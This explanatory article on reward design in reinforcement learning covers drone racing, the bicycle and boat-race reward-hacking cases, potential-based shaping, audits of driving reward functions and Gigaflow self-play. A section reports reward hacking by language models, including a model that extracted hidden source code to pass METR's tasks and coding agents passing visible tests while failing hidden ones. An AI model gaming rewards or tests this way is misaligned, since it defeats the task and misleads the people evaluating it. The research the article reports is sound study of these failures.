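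The new policy learned to avoid other drones. In simulated races between copies of the same policy, with up to eight drones, it had an average crash rate of 23.30%, compared with 77.99% for policies trained alone. Four copies of a policy trained alone all chose the same route and had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate. But in simulated races between different types of policy, the ones trained alone still took the most first places.

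Geles and colleagues also raced their policy on Swift's track against Schaepper, one of the champions from 2022. Both completed every trial when flying alone. In five one-on-one races, the policy completed the full distance every time, while Schaepper completed 53% of it on average. He was usually behind and took more risks to catch up, so his ability to change tactics did not always make him safer. When three autonomous drones raced against him, the policy's average fell to 92%, and his was 58%. But Schaepper had only the view from his drone's camera, while a motion-capture system gave the policy the position and velocity of every drone.

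## A simulated bicycle and a game boat that circled for reward

The Delft team and Smith and colleagues corrected their rewards only after a drone's motors had overheated and a robot had dived onto its head. Two older cases help explain how such errors arise and when a designer can prevent them. In 1998, a simulated bicycle rode in circles because of a reward meant to lead it to a goal. In 2016, a boat in a racing game circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race. Both are examples of *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high reward from a misspecified reward function without achieving the task's purpose. A theorem from 1999 shows how to prevent the bicycle's error, but it would not have prevented the boat's.

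### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that resembles Q-learning, but its targets use the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available. The parameter λ controls how far back each correction extends over recent steps.

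An untrained agent that steers at random will fall over long before it reaches a distant goal, so Randløv and Alstrøm gave their agent extra reward for progress, a technique called reward shaping that comes from behavioural psychology. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

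Some invented numbers show why circling earned reward. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 for every metre it gets nearer and nothing for every metre it gets farther away. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets 40 metres nearer during one half of the lap and 40 metres farther away during the other, so each lap earns 40. The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent also loses 1 for every metre it moves away.

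| Ride | Distance ridden | Reward if moving away costs 0 | Reward if moving away costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1,000 m | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 lap | 126 m | 40 | 0 |
| 25 laps | 3,142 m | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 laps | 12,566 m | 4,000 | 0 |

Without discounting, an agent that circles for more than 25 laps earns more than one that reaches the goal. Riding straight still earns about three times as much per metre, so an agent with a short horizon should prefer to ride straight if it can. Being unable to do so may have been part of the difficulty. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, reports that an agent trained with one reinforcement learning approach still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides.

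### A reward that cancels round a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres, and let γ be 1. Moving from 1,000 metres away to 999 earns −999 − (−1,000) = 1, and moving back earns −1. If the bicycle passes through three states and returns to the first, the extra rewards add up to

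[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The same happens on a loop of any length, which is why the last column of the table shows 0 for every number of laps.

When γ is below 1, a single loop can leave a remainder, but most of the terms still cancel over a whole episode. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step, discounted once, subtracts it again. After n steps, the discounted total is

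γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first term is zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. If the episode never ends and the potential stays within fixed limits, the term shrinks towards zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. When γ is 1, the proof also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state with zero potential.

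Shaping can still make learning much faster. In the earlier example of a car at the edge of its lane, the agent's first estimates, 0.5 for holding course and 0.4 for steering back, would have led it out of the lane. If the centre of the lane has a potential of 1, and the edge and the end of the episode have a potential of 0, then with γ at 0.9, steering back immediately earns 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 1.7. After one try, the agent's estimate for steering back is 0.85, so it prefers that to holding course. The correct values at the edge are still 1 for holding course and 1.7 for steering back, because the agent loses the centre's potential on the next step.

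Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial Q-values come from the potential, so this kind of shaping is equivalent to a better first guess at those values. Klassen's slides note that the ideal potential for a state is its true value under the best policy, which the designer usually has to estimate. In one of the test problems, an agent crosses a grid, each move gives a reward of −1, and a move works as intended 80% of the time. A state eight moves from the goal gets a potential of about −8 / 0.8 = −10.

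Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every task. (Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is harmless.) Another kind can still be safe in a particular task, but the designer has to check.

### A boat with the wrong objective

The theorem protects the objective the designer wrote down, even if it is the wrong one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

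The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, but it scored an average of 20% more than human players, so it would have looked like a better racer on the benchmark. It also scored more this way than it could have by completing the course normally.

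DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. If so, the boat's reward had the same flaw as the bicycle's, and a potential-based shaping reward would fix it. But this assumes that the agent also had a reward for finishing the race, which the points were meant to supplement, whereas in OpenAI's account the score was the objective. In that case, adding a potential-based reward for progress would have left circling as the best policy, because by the theorem such a reward doesn't change which policy is best. Replacing the points with that reward would not have worked either, because all policies would have had the same return, so the designer would still have had to add a reward for finishing.

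OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, since almost everyone would try to finish the race. It also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. A third suggestion was to infer a sensible reward from many similar games, but Clark and Amodei warned that this could fail too. If leaving the road carries only a small penalty in those games, an agent might wrongly give it little weight where the stakes are higher.

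### When a more capable agent does worse

A less capable agent might never have learned to time its turns in the lagoon, and might have scored points by following the course instead. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether greater capability makes reward hacking worse in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed *proxy rewards* and measured the results with the *true reward*, which represented what the designer wanted. For each proxy, they varied the size of the agent's networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

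| Simulated task | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
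| COVID policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Cost of treatment left out | Yes | No |

In the clearest example, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Its proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars, and the true reward was based on how long their journeys took. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the joining cars on the slip road, which let the more numerous cars on the motorway keep their speed.

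In another invented example of how this can raise the average, 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join, all with 900 metres to travel. If the car merges, all 20 travel at 18 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stays on the slip road, the others can travel at 20 metres per second and take 45 seconds. The average speed rises from 18 to 19 metres per second, even though one car is not moving. If that car is stuck for ten minutes, the average journey time rises from 50 to about 73 seconds.

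A larger network can represent more policies, and a better learning algorithm is more likely to find the one with the highest proxy reward. If that policy exploits a flaw, a more capable agent is more likely to learn it. Greater capability worsens model bias in the same way.

Pan and colleagues found similar effects when they changed other aspects of capability. In the traffic task, more precise control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In an Atari game whose proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly, longer training improved both rewards at first, but then the true reward fell. In most cases the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated, so a designer who compared them only on ordinary behaviour could easily have missed the problem. Sudden changes are also hard to predict from smaller networks, because the exploit may appear only once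 networks reach a certain size.

Four of the nine proxies caused no drop in true reward as the networks grew. In the Atari game with a penalty for shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points, even though the proxy did not reward points. Some agents also exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level. In the COVID task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward penalized the political damage from imposing restrictions before people could see the need for them.

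### Later tests on language models

The bicycle and the boat are old examples, and the agents that Pan and colleagues trained were small by current standards. Tests from 2026 use language models, and their results are mixed on whether more capable models hack their rewards more. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, much like the sudden changes in the traffic task. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended training with hacking rates of 45% to 50%.

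*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents. Both weak and strong models passed nearly all the tests they could see, but did worse on hidden tests of whether the software worked. The gap was large for weaker models and smaller for stronger ones, though it never disappeared. The trends probably differ because good software also passes the visible tests, so a strong coding model can pass them all without cheating. In the traffic task, merging properly earned less reward than stopping the car, so a more capable agent had a reason to stop it.

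More training does not always remove the problem either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small test environments that includes a boat race on a three-by-three grid. The models hacked their rewards, and reinforcement learning did not correct this.

Reward hacking can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long software tasks could be, in human working time, before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed half of them. The model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR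 did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

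## An audit of reward functions for driving

A designer can find some flaws in a reward function without training an agent, by adding up the reward for two imaginary drives and checking whether the better drive gets the higher total. Knox and colleagues, who worked at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, applied this test to reward functions from published research on driving and released the results in 2021. In most of the reward functions they could test, a drive that ended in a crash earned more than leaving the car parked.

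### The papers and the eight checks

Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers. They included all 13 they had found on the subject at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked ten as "focus papers" and tried to establish every detail of the task in each. They did this mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Kendall and colleagues' paper on Wayve's car is not among the ten.

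| Check | What to look for | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers |
| 2. Wrong order | Two drives that people rank one way and the reward function ranks the other way | 7 of 9 testable functions |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A higher crash rate than people would accept | All 9 testable functions |
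| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad habits of trained agents that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no effect on the reward | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | One outcome that counts twice | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward that serve only to make training work | All 8 teams that described their process |
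| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details of the task | 9 of 10 focus papers |

Failing any of the first four checks shows a problem, while failing one of the others is only a warning. For example, a reward for progress that ignores passengers gives the agent no reason to avoid harsh braking, and a function with separate penalties for collisions and repair bills counts damage to the car twice.

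### Rewards for a way of driving

Thirteen papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. Some of the reward functions encouraged the car to stay near the middle of its lane or to overtake. Others penalised it for changing lanes, turning the steering wheel or having its indicator on. These are rules of thumb for driving, and they are wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

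A penalty for fuel use can also conflict with safety, since hard acceleration sometimes prevents a collision. But people care about fuel costs, so a correctly weighted penalty leads to a sensible compromise. Few people care about lane position for its own sake, so an agent that gives up safety or time to stay centred makes the drive worse.

Shaping is harmless if it leaves the best policy unchanged, as the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues does. None of the eight focus papers with shaping discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward. Only one described a harmful effect, in which a car in a racing game always tried to stay in the middle of the track and so did not take the best line.

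Only three of the eight papers reported the returns of their trained policies. Most used other measures, such as how often the car crashed. Without the returns, readers can't easily tell whether an agent that crashes often learned badly or had a reward function that made crashing worthwhile.

### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that everyone with an interest in the car would prefer it to stay parked. They then estimated the undiscounted return for each case and for a successful trip. They left one focus paper out of this check because collisions appeared to be impossible in its task.

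In seven of the remaining nine, the crash had the higher return. The table shows three of those seven, then the two that passed. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Following turn commands in CARLA | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
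| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Each reward function has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The crash figure in the last row is calculated from the paper's formula. Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which omits the effect of the car's speed, but the result they later report matches the full formula.

The collision penalties were often tiny compared with the rewards for driving. In the first row, the agent earned 1 for every metre of progress, and the penalty for a crash with maximum damage was 0.00002, equal to the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre. In the second row, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian was 100, which the car earned in 0.17 seconds at 60 km/h.

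A successful trip had the highest return under all nine functions, so an agent that could drive safely still had a reason to do so. The flaw therefore does not show that the agents learned to crash. It matters when the agent can't expect to arrive safely, for example in thick fog. A sensible person would then leave the car parked, but under seven of the nine functions the agent would earn more by setting off.

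The two functions that passed were the only two of the nine without shaping. They had a small penalty for each step and a much larger one for a collision, but no reward for each metre or step of progress. Such a reward adds up over the length of the drive, while the collision penalty applies only once. Wayve's reward, which had no penalty for a takeover, would fail the same test, although a safety driver was there to prevent a crash.

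### How many kilometres per crash

A reward function can rank a parked car above a certain crash and still make very dangerous driving worthwhile. The third check therefore asks how likely a successful trip must be before setting off is as good as staying parked. That probability, p, is the *indifference point*:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the return of each drive. A policy with this p has p / (1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds half a trip. If L is the length of a full trip, the crash rate at the indifference point is therefore

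km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) · L

Take an invented 1 km trip on which progress earns 10 points, spread evenly along the way. A crash halfway costs C, so it has a return of 5 − C, and parking has a return of 0. The first formula becomes

0 = 10p + (1 − p)(5 − C)

which gives p = (C − 5) / (C + 5). There are then (C − 5) / 10 successful trips per crash, and adding the last half kilometre leaves

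km per crash = C / 10

| Crash penalty C | Return of the crash | When driving is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Always, even if a crash is certain |
| 100 | −95 | With less than one crash per 10 km |
| 10,000 | −9,995 | With less than one crash per 1,000 km |
| 8,000,000 | −7,999,995 | With less than one crash per 800,000 km |

With a reward of 10 and a crash penalty of 100, driving is worthwhile even for a car that crashes every 11 km. The penalty would have to be about 8 million to make driving worthwhile only for a car that travels at least 800,000 km per crash.

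Of the two functions that passed the second check, the one for crossing a junction had an indifference point of 0.11 km per crash, and the one for driving through a crowd had 1.02 km per crash. Knox and colleagues compared these with the rate of police-reported crashes among US drivers, from a 2017 AAA Foundation report. They also estimated the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as this teenager would still score higher by driving than by parking.

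The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor collisions, and a kilometre through a simulated crowd is harder than an average kilometre on the road. Also, one of the nine tasks was a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world safety standards. But these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

### Why designers keep the penalty low

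One objection to a penalty of 8 million is that it would teach the car not to move. In the example, a beginner that crashes every 100 metres earns 10 points per kilometre and is penalised for ten crashes, so it does better to stay parked unless C is below 1. While parked, it gets none of the practice it needs to become safer. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents trained with only a collision penalty ended up at speeds near zero, though this is an extreme case because they earned nothing for progress.

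Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but suggest two ways to avoid it. The agent can start from a policy that already drives well, so it has something to gain from moving. Or the designer can start with a low penalty and raise it as the agent improves. In the example, C could rise to 100 once the car drives more than 10 km between crashes, and to 8 million once it drives more than 800,000 km. The low penalties are a temporary form of shaping and stop affecting which policy is best once the penalty reaches its full value.

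Neither suggestion makes crashes easier to learn from once they are rare. If one trip in 800,000 ends in a crash with a penalty of 8 million points, the average penalty is 10 points per trip, but nearly every trip has no penalty. Estimating that average to within about 10% takes around 100 crashes, or 80 million trips.

### Choosing the weights

All eight teams that described their design process wrote down a weighted sum, trained an agent, and changed the weights or terms until it drove well enough. This would tend to remove obvious loopholes, which may be why the audit found no catastrophic ones. But the final weights may suit only the algorithm and conditions the team used for tuning. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial ones, which would give it more time to find an exploit. They consider trial and error appropriate for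 a separate shaping reward, or when an agent's behaviour shows designers that they misunderstood what they wanted.

Even a single term can be hard to define. If reward is proportional to progress along the route, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. Combining terms with different units is even harder, so Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar, a death would count as much as 11.6 million kilometres.

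### Limiting crashes instead of pricing them

*Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer specify an acceptable crash rate without choosing a penalty. The reward covers only progress, and crashes count as a separate cost with a limit d on its expected total:

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here cₜ is 1 if the car crashes at step t and 0 otherwise, so the second sum is the average number of crashes per trip. To allow one crash per 800,000 trips, the designer sets d to 1/800,000. V. S. Borkar published an actor-critic algorithm for such problems in 2005.

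A common method is to train the agent on its reward minus λ times its cost, and to adjust λ after each batch of trips:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))

The number η sets the size of the adjustment. With a limit of one crash per 100 trips and an η of 1,000, λ rises by 40 if the car crashes on 5% of its trips. If the crash rate later falls to 0.5%, λ drops by 5. λ has the same role as the penalty C, but the algorithm finds the value of λ. If λ starts low, the method also resembles Knox and colleagues' suggestion of raising the penalty gradually.

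Some of the earlier problems remain. A parked car satisfies any limit on crashes, so λ can still grow so large that the agent stops moving. The algorithm also has to measure the crash rate, which takes as many trips as before. Once the car is within the limit, the agent gains nothing from driving more safely. If riskier driving is faster, the best policy may crash as often as the limit allows.

A limit on an average also doesn't guarantee the safety of any single trip. Suppose two policies both meet a limit of one crash per 1,000 trips. The first has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing on every trip. The second never crashes in clear weather but always crashes in thick fog, which it meets on one trip in 1,000. In a city where one trip in 50 has thick fog, the second policy would crash on 20 trips in 1,000.

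A designer could set a separate limit for fog or limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of trips. Both limits still apply to averages, so protecting each trip requires checking what the car is about to do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model, adds such a check on top of the car's motion-planning software. It calculates the worst-case time to a collision for manoeuvres such as braking and giving way. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no leading reinforcement learning method for driving that used it. This kind of check can work only if the car detects the other road users.

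### Driving rewards since the audit

The 2024 review found many of the same problems as Knox and colleagues. Most of the reward functions still added up their terms, often without weights, and the simplest applied the same penalty to a minor bump as to hitting a pedestrian at speed. None adapted to the driving context. The review also points out that if an obstacle blocks the road, the penalties for waiting can eventually exceed the penalty for driving into it. In the roundabout task from the earlier audit, the agent lost 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, so waiting more than ten seconds was penalized more than a collision.

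Weighted sums were still typical in 2025, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Shaping also remains in use. For example, the reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a penalty for distance from the lane centre. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that staying near the centre line was among the ten most common kinds of term in 200 reward functions that a language model wrote for the racing game.

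Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced the usual sum with a simpler reward:

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (soft penalties) − T

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding. A major infraction ends the episode, and T is 1 for a collision or running a red light. The whole route is worth 100, so the agent can't keep earning reward by repeating the same behaviour.

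An older summed reward encouraged the car to match a desired speed, which was zero at a red light, so some agents waited through the green phase to collect more reward at the next red. When Jaeger and colleagues used four times as much data in each training update, the average benchmark score fell from 34 to 2 with the older reward and rose from 21 to 38 with the simpler one.

However, the simpler reward fails Knox and colleagues' second check. A crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, and parking earns 0. T would have to be more than 50 for parking to score higher, but Jaeger and colleagues kept it small so that the agent would not learn early in training to avoid driving.

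Other researchers rank the objectives instead of weighting them. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. It might let a car cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry, but only if this does not risk a collision. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) gives higher-ranked rules more weight in the reward. The reward is still a single number, so several minor gains could in principle outweigh a serious violation.

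*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by estimating a separate value for each objective. The agent starts with the most important objective, rules out actions that are clearly worse, and moves on to the next objective. Small differences count as ties, because otherwise a negligible gain in clearance could outweigh any amount of progress and the car might never move. In CARLA, the method had a higher success rate and fewer collisions than the baselines. The ranking can also come from people. The algorithm in *ScenicRules* (2026) swaps the priorities of groups of rules to match human judgements of example drives.

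Researchers now commonly start from a good policy, as Knox and colleagues suggested. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that train a policy to imitate human drivers and then refine it, often with reinforcement learning. Some of these methods reward the policy with a benchmark score that combines collisions, comfort and progress. Training and testing then have the same objective, as Knox and colleagues recommended, but a high score is no longer independent evidence that the car drives well.

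Other methods in the survey learn the reward, for example by training a model on people's choices between pairs of drives. This can capture qualities that are hard to write as rules. Knox and colleagues warn that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without knowing the true objective, although their checks can expose some errors.

Learned rewards can also include safe shaping. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learned a shaping potential for robot arms from five demonstrations of each task. They say their method eliminates reward hacking, but the guarantee covers only the shaping.

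The 2024 review found no automatic framework for validating driving rewards, but parts of one exist. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a search for situations that expose a flawed reward. One situation, a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, looked easy, but the car crashed. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the second check into a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. The score is only as reliable as the preferences the person gives.

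Language models can now also do the trial and error of designing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward function, trains a policy with it and revises it based on the results. One of them, CARD, checks before training whether a new reward function ranks earlier successes above earlier failures. In tests on simulated robots, some policies still scored well but behaved badly. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but both researchers who rated them judged all nine unnatural. A care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

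*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes an agent that received a reward of 0.02 for every step forward in a small grid world. It walked in circles and completed its task only about 5% of the time. The system detected the problem by comparing the agent's reward with its success rate. Success is easy to define in a grid world, but the same comparison for driving would first need a measure of success without the reward's flaws.

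## Driving policies trained in simulated traffic

Serious crashes are too rare for a test fleet to give a driving agent much practice in avoiding them. Recordings of human drivers help less than their volume suggests, because most recorded miles are routine lane following, gentle curves and ordinary stops (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, *TerraZero*, 2026).

A simulator can supply the missing practice, but the simulated car needs other traffic to react to. In *self-play*, copies of the learner drive the other vehicles, so nobody has to write rules for them or record real drivers. Every vehicle gathers experience for the same policy, and the traffic becomes more skilful as the learner improves.

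### Gigaflow: 1.6 billion kilometres without a human driver

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy through self-play on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each world. The full run simulated about 9,500 years of driving in less than ten days. It cost less than $8,000, based on the team's estimate of under $5 per million km.

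Gigaflow is fast because it doesn't draw any images. It represents a road as a set of flat four-sided pieces, a vehicle as a rectangle, and a collision as an overlap between two rectangles. The roads come from eight synthetic towns in CARLA with 136 km of lanes. The team stretched, skewed and mirrored these towns to make 128 variants. Vehicles start at random places and drive to random destinations, with up to three waypoints.

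The policy receives:

- its own speed, acceleration, steering angle, size and position in the lane
- points along the nearby lanes, with the distance from each to the next goal
- the nearby road edges
- stop lines and the state of traffic lights
- the position, direction, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres

The driving policy doesn't receive the other road users' destinations. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses one of 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

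### Proximal policy optimisation

The team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the actor-critic method that also trained the racing drone Swift. Unlike the algorithm in Wayve's car, PPO doesn't keep a store of old experience. It works in rounds:

1. Drive with the current policy for a short time and record every action, along with the probability the policy gave it.
2. Calculate each action's *advantage* A, which is how much better or worse things went than the critic had expected.
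3. Make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit.
4. Discard the data and start again with the new policy.

The limit is there because the data come from the old policy and say little about a very different one. PPO maximises

E[ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Gigaflow's ε was 0.2. Suppose the policy braked before a merge, an action to which it had given a probability of 20%, and the advantage was 2. Raising the probability to 24% makes ρ 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it to 40% still gives 2.4, so the update has no reason to go beyond 24%. If the advantage had been −2, there would be nothing to gain from going below 16%.

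Gigaflow can discard its data after each round because generating more takes very little compute, whereas doing this with a real car would be impractical. The team also discarded about 80% of the steps before learning from them. Most were ordinary driving that the critic had predicted correctly, so their advantage was close to zero. Leaving these steps out made training 2.3 times as fast and produced a better policy.

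Harder skills took more training to learn. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After ten billion, those in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, all the vehicles merged reliably.

### Random reward weights

If every copy of the policy drove identically, it would learn to deal only with drivers like itself. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore drew new reward weights for each vehicle at the start of each episode. These were some of the main terms:

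| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or destination | 1 |
| Collision | A penalty between 0 and 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | A penalty between 0 and 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | A penalty between 0 and 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | A penalty between 0 and 0.1 for each type, at every step |

The policy receives its own vehicle's weights as inputs, so one network can drive cautiously or recklessly, and a user can choose cautious weights without retraining it. The policy must cope with other vehicles whose weights it does not receive, including some that run red lights and a few that drive on the wrong side. The team also had up to 5% of vehicles occasionally fail to see others and up to 10% brake for no reason.

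Even the most cautious reward weights seem to penalise collisions too lightly by the standards of Knox and colleagues' audit. The penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is at most 4, and the reward for reaching a single destination is 1. If a crash ends the trip and the smaller reward terms are ignored, setting off has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in five ends in a crash. The trained policy crashed far less often than that, so the low penalty would matter mainly in conditions where the policy could not drive safely.

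The discount factor was 0.999, which gives a horizon of about five minutes, compared with one second for Wayve's car. Even so, waiting ten seconds at a red light reduces the value of reaching the destination by about 3%, and waiting a minute reduces it by 18%. With a red-light penalty of 0.1, an agent that weighed only this penalty against the delay in reaching its destination would wait ten seconds but would run the light rather than wait a minute. The team therefore limited red lights in training to ten seconds, and reports that the policy also waited at the longer lights it sometimes met in tests.

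### Benchmark results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training:

| Benchmark | Test | Previous best score | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of 1 to 3 km with scripted hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes based on recorded driving in four cities | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Eight-second scenes based on Waymo's recordings | At most 94.3 | 99.2 |

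It is impressive that a single policy beat all the previous best systems, since each of those was trained or designed for one benchmark. However, its lead on nuPlan is small, and the team calculated the Waymax score with its own formula because that benchmark has no overall score.

The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The team reviewed each one and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another vehicle swerved into the car or the scene began with a collision. The team published videos of these cases so others can check its judgements.

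The starting positions in the recorded scenes came from real traffic, but in both nuPlan and Waymax a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the other vehicles. It adjusts a vehicle's speed to the gap ahead while the vehicle follows a fixed path. The abstract therefore overstates these tests when it describes them as "amidst human drivers". Good results are evidence that the policy can handle drivers unlike itself, but not that it can negotiate with people.

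### 17.5 years between incidents

In the best-known result, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or just over 3 million km, between incidents in Gigaflow itself. An incident was any collision or departure from the road, but running a red light did not count.

The team made this test easier than training in several ways:

- There were 50 vehicles in each world, all with cautious reward weights.
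- The random disturbances to the vehicles' motion were gone, and the traffic lights followed a regular pattern.
- The policy made 15 decisions a second instead of about three.
- Each vehicle appeared 10 cm larger on every side, which encouraged the others to leave more room.

Each episode lasted ten minutes, so 17.5 years per incident means an average of one incident in about 920,000 short drives. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, for reference, a US average of about 829,000 km driven per police-reported crash. Gigaflow's definition of an incident is stricter, but its drivers all shared one policy and were trying to be careful, and the simulation had no rain, worn tyres or drunk drivers.

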